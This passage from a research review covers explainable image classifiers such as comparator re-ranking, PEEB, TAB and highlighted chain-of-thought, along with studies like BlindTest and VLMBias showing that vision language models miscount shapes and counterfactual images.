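and the label with the highest score wins. In an invented example, C gives one species 0.5 and another 0.3. The comparator finds a poor match for the first (0.2) and a good one for the second (0.9). The products are 0.10 and 0.27, so the second species wins.

The comparator works better when trained on hard cases. The team paired each training image with its nearest neighbors from wrong classes that C considered likely. This gave 88.59% accuracy on birds, compared with 86.55% when the wrong classes were random and 85.83% for the original classifier. The method also raised accuracy on cars from 89.73% to 91.06% and on dogs from 85.82% to 86.31%. When the team re-ranked the birds using only ordinary feature similarity, accuracy was 60.20%, compared with 87.72% using only the comparator.

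This method provides examples and improves accuracy, but it is further from Rudin's ideal than the 2022 classifiers are. The example images show what the comparator compared, but both C and the comparator remain black boxes. The method is also about 7.3 times slower than C alone.

Sixty lay people judged bird labels, half of them wrong, with five examples either from the predicted species or from five different species:

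| Examples shown | Overall | When the label was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted species only | 54.55% | 90.99% | 22.28% |
| Five likely species | 64.58% | 79.78% | 49.31% |

People caught more than twice as many errors with the wider selection, but they also rejected more correct labels. Those rejections matter in ordinary use, where far fewer than half the labels are wrong. If the classifier is right 88.59% of the time, these figures imply that people would be right about 76% of the time with five species and 83% with one. They would do better by accepting every label. The wider selection is better than showing one species only if more than about 29% of the labels are wrong, or if missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a correct label. It might therefore suit a system that shows people only the cases the classifier is unsure about.

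### Explanations in words

Matching images shows a user that two birds look alike but doesn't name the feature they share. *PEEB* (Pham, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead classifies birds using written descriptions. GPT-4 described 12 body parts for every species. PEEB locates these parts in a photograph and measures how well each one matches each species' description of it. It then adds up the 12 matches to score each species, without using the species' name.

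Because the text is part of the classifier, a user can change the classifier by editing the text. PEEB misclassified an eastern bluebird, which was not on its list of 200 species, as an indigo bunting. The team copied the bunting's descriptions, rewrote the ones for the throat and wings, and added the edited set as a 201st species. PEEB then classified the bird correctly without retraining, but with only 4.45% confidence.

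Pham and colleagues also tested whether PEEB uses its text descriptions. When they randomly swapped the descriptions between species, PEEB's accuracy fell from 64.33% to 0.88%, close to random guessing. The same swap barely changed the accuracy of an earlier method, from 53.78% to 52.88%, because that method gave CLIP the species names along with the descriptions and relied on the names.

After further training on the test species, PEEB reached 88.80% accuracy on birds and 92.20% on dogs, better than the earlier explainable classifiers in the comparison. The best black boxes reached 90.10% and 97.00%. Training on a large extra collection of bird photographs raised the accuracy of a lower-resolution version of PEEB from 77.80% to 86.73%.

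A bigger worry is the accuracy of the descriptions. The team checked those of 20 species and found that on average 45% did not accurately describe the bird. A classifier can therefore depend on text that is wrong. One possible reason is that PEEB learned in training to associate certain words with certain birds, regardless of what the words mean.

Concept bottleneck models have a similar problem. They predict a set of named features, such as wing color, and compute the label from those features alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines leakage as the model using extra information about the input that the predicted features carry. Suppose a model gives "red wings" a score of 0.71 for one species and 0.74 for another. The model could use that small difference to identify the species, even if the difference has nothing to do with how red the wings are.

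*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrates this on artificial data in which the features contain no information about the label. A model that passed on graded scores was still highly accurate, but when it could pass on only yes or no, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should. Restricting the model to yes or no may not always be enough, because Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can capture a surprising amount about the data.

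PEEB's matches are graded scores, so leakage is possible there too, though none of these papers tested for it. The scrambling experiment can't rule it out, because scrambling would destroy a learned code as well as the words' meaning. Species that the team kept out of training provide better evidence, because PEEB could not have learned a code for them. In one such test, it identified 41.74% of images of unseen species, compared with 80.78% for species it had seen. So PEEB uses some of the words' meaning, and correcting some descriptions also raised accuracy by ten points for the species they described.

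### Correcting where the model looks

People who can see which image patches a classifier used might be able to choose better ones. *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the classifier CHM-Corr. Eighteen people with machine-learning expertise made 1,400 decisions about bird labels. Some could select patches and watch the answer change, while others saw a fixed explanation. Accuracy was 73.57% when people could select patches and 72.68% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

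People seem to have treated a stable answer as a correct one. When CHM-Corr was initially wrong, they caught the error 52.55% of the time if it kept its label after the edits, and 65.43% of the time if the edits led it to the right label. The team suggests that editing helped little because the birds were already large and centered, and because CHM-Corr often stayed wrong wherever people directed its attention.

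In *TAB*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to a vision language model that describes the difference between two pictures. In such models, attention weights control how much each image patch contributes to the next step. Most models calculate many sets of these weights in parallel and also let information bypass them. When the team edited the attention weights in an existing model, its captions did not change, so a picture of those weights was a poor guide to what affected the captions.

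TAB (Transformer Attention Bottleneck) replaces the last such layer with a single set of weights and removes the shortcut. The weights on the patches add up to between 0 and 1, and if the total is 0, no visual information gets through. During training, the team rewarded the model for putting its attention inside boxes drawn around the changed object.

When the team set all the weights to zero, the model always output a caption of no change. When its caption was wrong, they replaced its attention with the correct location. This raised the share of changes it detected from 94.30% to 100% on computer-generated scenes, but on photographs the share of captions naming the right object rose only from 88.92% to 91.49%. Even when directed to the right place, the model could misidentify what was there, the same weakness that heatmaps had with dog breeds.

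TAB's effect on caption quality was mixed. On surveillance images, it scored 5.3 points higher than the original model when both used small patches and 6.8 points lower when both used large ones. On the other two datasets, it scored about the same or slightly higher. Its attention was accurate largely because of the boxes. It found the changed object in 98.40% of the altered photographs with them, but in only 32.24% without them. The corrections came from existing annotations, so the experiment shows that editing works but not that users would know what to edit.

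### Highlights in a language model's answer

None of these designs has been shown to work on a general-purpose model. Pham and colleagues leave ImageNet and open-ended questions about images to future work, and Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues do the same for general-purpose VLMs such as LLaVA. Giang Nguyen's news page, *All Updates*, lists a 2025 step toward general-purpose models, a paper on interpretable question answering over tables with language models.

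In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only on text. Their prompting method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, uses eight worked examples to show the model how to repeat the question with its key facts marked, then answer step by step and mark where it uses each fact. The user sees matching colors in the question and the answer. The link between explanation and answer is looser than in the earlier designs, because the model writes the marks itself and nothing forces its answer to depend on them.

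The models were more accurate with the prompt than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, by two to three points on most kinds of task and by 11.38 points on familiar puzzles with a changed condition. Part of the gain doesn't depend on good highlighting. When random phrases were marked in the answers of the worked examples, the models still scored 1.21 points higher than with ordinary reasoning.

The team then asked 63 students to judge answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with up to two minutes for each. Half the answers were wrong.

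| Answer shown | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| With highlights | 47.26 s | 84.48% | 54.83% |
| Without highlights | 62.38 s | 78.82% | 72.21% |

People were faster with highlights and more willing to accept the model's answers, including the wrong ones. In one case, a football report described three field goals in the fourth quarter. The model missed the third and did not highlight it, and users accepted its answer of "two". The highlights draw attention to the facts the model used, which doesn't help if the mistake is a fact it left out.

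Highlights thus have the opposite effect to examples from several species, which made people more suspicious. They help overall when the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The team estimates that highlights raise people's accuracy by an average of 3.33 points across 17 sets of questions, but lower it on a set of spatial questions that the models often got wrong. The team warns of "a false sense of reliability", especially in medicine, law and finance.

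The size of the effect is uncertain because the time limit may explain some of it. If someone ran out of time, the team recorded the verdict as "incorrect". People without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would have made them look better at catching errors and worse at accepting right answers, which is the pattern in the table.

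## Do vision language models still fail on simple images?

Vision language models (VLMs) score well on tests about charts, documents and college-level diagrams, but those scores depend on knowledge and good guessing as well as vision. Gemini, for example, can answer 42.9% of the questions in one of these tests, MMMU, without the picture. To test vision alone, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, drew pictures that require almost no knowledge to understand. Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi is Nguyen's doctoral student, and Nguyen is the last author.

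### Circles, lines and a subway map

Their test set, BlindTest, borrows its idea from eye exams. The team didn't use real eye charts because these are all over the internet and GPT-4o already read them very well. BlindTest has seven tasks (overlapping circles and pentagons belong to the same one). The team gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best of the four. Accuracy (%) was:

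| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.33 | 56.84 | 75.36 |
| Judge whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.00 | 86.70 | 90.82 |
| Name the letter inside a red oval | 5.77 | 79.36 | 87.88 |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.00 | 39.44 | 66.46 |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.00 | 30.99 | 77.71 |
| Count nested squares | 25.00 | 74.99 | 92.08 |
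| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.55 | 47.35 | 74.26 |
| Count single-colored routes on a subway map | 33.33 | 48.90 | 58.19 |
| Average | 24.00 | 58.07 | 77.84 |

The team expected people to score 100%, which is plausible but is an assumption, not a measurement.

Many of the errors depend on spacing. GPT-4o was right 98% of the time when two circles overlapped by a quarter of their diameter, but only 18% of the time when a gap of a twentieth of the diameter separated them. When the gap was half the diameter, it was right 96% of the time. The narrow gap is about 3 to 14 pixels wide, depending on the drawing. When models misidentified a circled letter, they usually named one next to it.

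In a March 2025 revision, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the shapes and letters much further apart and reported that the models' accuracy was then close to 100%. They also redrew the subway map with straighter routes, and three models scored between 95% and 99% when only one route left each station. So the models could understand the questions. Worked examples and instructions to reason step by step did not raise their scores on the original drawings.

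Spacing does not explain all the errors. In the first version of the paper, all four models counted five overlapping circles perfectly, but accuracy fell almost to zero when the team added a sixth. The Olympic logo has five overlapping circles, and when Gemini was shown more than five, it answered "five" 98.95% of the time. It made the same mistake only 1.04% of the time with pentagons, which don't form a famous logo. This looks more like memory overriding vision than poor eyesight, and Nguyen's group later built a separate test for this.

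### Where the detail gets lost

The team first suspected late fusion. Most VLMs join two separately trained networks: a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers called features, and a language model, which takes those features and the question as input. In late fusion, the encoder processes the image without using the question. If the question is about a tiny gap between two circles, the features may therefore leave out the gap. Nguyen gave this explanation in TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024), stressing that the models "do NOT get to see the question" at that stage.

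The abstract on the conference page gives a slightly different cause, the "tokenization" of images, which means cutting them into pieces a language model can process. The conference paper itself still gives late fusion as the cause, so these guesses overlapped, and one did not replace the other.

In the March 2025 revision, which added the subtitle "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words", the team tested where the detail disappears. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal features to find out what information those features contain. The team froze the vision encoders of two small open VLMs and trained a probe on the encoder's features to answer a BlindTest question without the language model.

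| Task | Probe on the encoder's features | The full VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Two circles | over 99% | 73–84% |
| Line crossings | over 99% | 33–38% |

The probes did equally well on features taken just before they enter the language model. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language model receives the information it needs but fails to decode it into a correct answer.

This result also weakens the simplest version of the late-fusion explanation, because the encoders produced features that contained the answer without the question as input. The team still offers late fusion as a possible cause. It could be one in a looser sense, if the language model can't use the features well because it had little part in shaping them.

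The comparison between the probe and the language model is uneven, because the circle probe was trained on 8,880 labeled drawings of this kind and the VLM answered without such training. The probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that a general-purpose model should have found it. Training on the tasks may not be enough, though, since in the first version the team fine-tuned a larger open VLM on them and it still did not perform well. The probes cover only two of the seven tasks, and nobody outside OpenAI and Google can run them on GPT-4o or Gemini.

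Independent work by Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), *VLMs Need Words*, supports the diagnosis. They also found that VLMs often fail at tasks requiring fine detail even when their internal representations contain it. They attribute this to training that concentrates on moving visual information into text, which leaves the models able to reason only about things they have words for. A model has a word for a chicken, for example, but not for the exact position of a line on a white page.

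Rahmanzadehgervi now gives a similar account in Wingard's *Doctoral student in CSSE is lead author on research paper* (2026). He says models try to fit every visual detail into the "language space" at once, in case a question is about it, so a small detail "gets lost in the crush of information". The probes show that the detail fails to reach the answer, but crowding is his interpretation of why.

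### "Blind" or short-sighted?

The first version of the abstract compared the models' vision, at best, to that of a person with myopia and, at worst, to "an intelligent person that is blind making educated guesses". Simon Willison, a software developer with a popular blog about language models, objected the day after the paper came out. In his post *Vision language models are blind* (2024), he welcomed the list of failures but wrote, "I don't think they justify that conclusion". He argued that trouble with geometry doesn't make a vision model blind, just as being unable to count the letters in a word doesn't make a language model useless.

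The paper's numbers support him. Guessing without seeing the drawings would average about 24% accuracy, and the models averaged 58.07%. They answered the questions about two circles correctly 86.70% of the time, and their errors clustered where the shapes were close together, which would not happen if they were guessing blindly.

The wording soon became milder. By August 2024, TechTalks was quoting a version that compared the models only to an intelligent person with myopia, who sees fine details as blurry. A workshop version, *Vision language models fail to translate detailed visual features into words*, omits "blind" from its title, although the main paper has kept the word. It is unclear whether Willison's criticism influenced these changes. The probes have since cast doubt on "blurry" too, at least for the two models tested, because those models' encoders captured the gap between the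 circles almost perfectly.

In the TechTalks interview, Nguyen advised caution in using VLMs for any task outside the areas where someone has tested them thoroughly, however simple the task seems. Nguyen also suggested that the models might share a major limitation in their architecture, because models from several companies failed in the same way. The advice holds whatever the cause, but the architectural explanation has less support now that the probes have ruled out the encoder as the cause, since training could produce the same failure.

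### Chickens with three legs

The results with the Olympic circles suggested that a model's prior knowledge can make it misread an image. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with counterfactual images, which show a familiar subject with one known detail changed. An Vo, the first author, is at KAIST, and Nguyen was one of two senior advisers.

Earlier tests of this kind often put a false statement into the question, so it was hard to tell whether the picture or the wording had misled the model. Vo's team asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" An image generator added the extra legs and altered the logos, and people checked every picture. Computer code drew the rest. The test set, VLMBias, covers seven subjects. The table gives the average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini:

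| Subject | Typical change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A chicken has three legs | 2.12% |
| Logos | An Adidas logo has four stripes | 6.13% |
| Flags | A star or stripe is added or missing | 9.25% |
| Chess pieces | One piece is missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Game boards | The board has an extra row or column | 2.26% |
| Optical illusions | Two circles that usually only look unequal really are | 50.87% |
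| Patterned grids | One cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Average | | 17.05% |

The illusion questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would give 50%. Without them, the average is about 11%.

On unmodified images, all five models scored 100%. This shows that they knew the subjects, but not that they could count, since a model that answered "four legs" whenever it recognized a dog would also score 100%. The wrong answers are better evidence of bias. The team wrote down in advance the answer that common knowledge would suggest for each picture, and 75.70% of the models' answers matched it. When the team added the subject's name to the image, such as "Adidas", accuracy fell by another two to six points.

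A linear probe on an encoder's features counted legs with 95.26% accuracy, so the features contained the visual information needed for counting. As with BlindTest, the failure seems to come after encoding.

Next, the team removed the background, leaving only the parts to be counted or a much less recognizable setting. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of biased answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%. Recognizing the subject was therefore a large part of the problem. But accuracy rose only about half as much as bias fell, so many of the answers that stopped being biased were still wrong. The five leading models were also poor at counting. Molmo and Moondream, which were trained specifically to count, averaged 36.02% on the original counterfactual images, about twice the leading models' score.

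Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. Showing them examples of five-legged pumas didn't help either, and some models replied that the examples might be mistaken.

People given limited time scored between about 45% and 96%. The top of that range is far above any model's score, but the bottom shows that people can also miss an extra leg when they are rushed.

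### Does thinking longer help?

Vo and colleagues compared reasoning length with accuracy in models that reason before answering. On some of the questions, accuracy rose with length to about 40%, then fell. They attribute the fall to "overthinking", but it may be partly because the models set their own reasoning length and probably reasoned longest about the pictures that were hardest for them. Separating the two explanations would require making a model reason for different lengths of time about the same picture. One model, o3, did no reasoning on 36.1% of the questions.

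In a Bluesky thread in June 2025, Nguyen claimed that tools do not help overconfident models. When the paper's team tested this by letting o4-mini write code to crop and enlarge the image, its accuracy rose only from 23.18% to 25.08%. But the model used the tools on just 29.66% of the questions, and when it did, its accuracy kept rising the longer it worked, so the tools seem to have been useful. Nguyen's claim is right about the overall result, but that result doesn't show that cropping and zooming can't fix these errors. Removing backgrounds also raised accuracy, which suggests that cropping could help, since a tight crop around the legs would hide much of the chicken.

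### What has changed by late 2026

Vo and colleagues found GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in 2025, similarly poor and biased on VLMBias. Wingard reports that *Nature Communications AI & Computing* has accepted an extended version of the BlindTest paper, in which eight models average 46% on seven tasks. That is lower than the earlier 58.07%, but a different mix of models could lower the average without any model getting worse. Wingard does not name the eight models, and the conference paper had already tested eight open models that did worse than the four commercial ones. The 46% is therefore not evidence about the best models of 2026.

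Psychologists found a similar pattern when they gave VLMs neuropsychological tests designed for people. Their study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* found widespread visual deficits, according to the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026). Some people also have trouble separating two overlapping shapes, but Katherine Storrs, one of the researchers, calls the models' combination of problems "an incredibly rare pattern of deficits in a human". She suggests that the models have these problems because their training data contain plenty of named objects but few captions describing the size, shape and position of lines. This fits the findings of Shahgir's team. If she is right, better captions might help without a new architecture.

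Wording also matters, not only spacing. In *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, Trafton (2025) asked models about objects on an uncluttered table, such as whether one was to the left of another. Accuracy could fall when he replaced a question with a logically equivalent one.

The newest models do much better on some spatial tasks. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model draws an apartment's floor plan from about 20 photographs. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, matching the human score, on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. This is hard to reconcile with a general claim that VLMs can't handle spatial information. But it doesn't show that Gemini can count overlapping pentagons, which, unlike drawing a floor plan, requires an exact answer.

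Models still have difficulty inspecting images closely. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models 161 questions about scientific images, and tools for examining the images and running code. Gemini 4 Carbon came first, answering 64% of the questions correctly on all three tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 60% and 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls. Using tools more evidently doesn't guarantee better answers, which gives some support to Nguyen's remark about tools, but overconfidence can't explain the errors of a model that checks so often. The questions also require scientific knowledge, so a wrong answer may not be a failure of vision.
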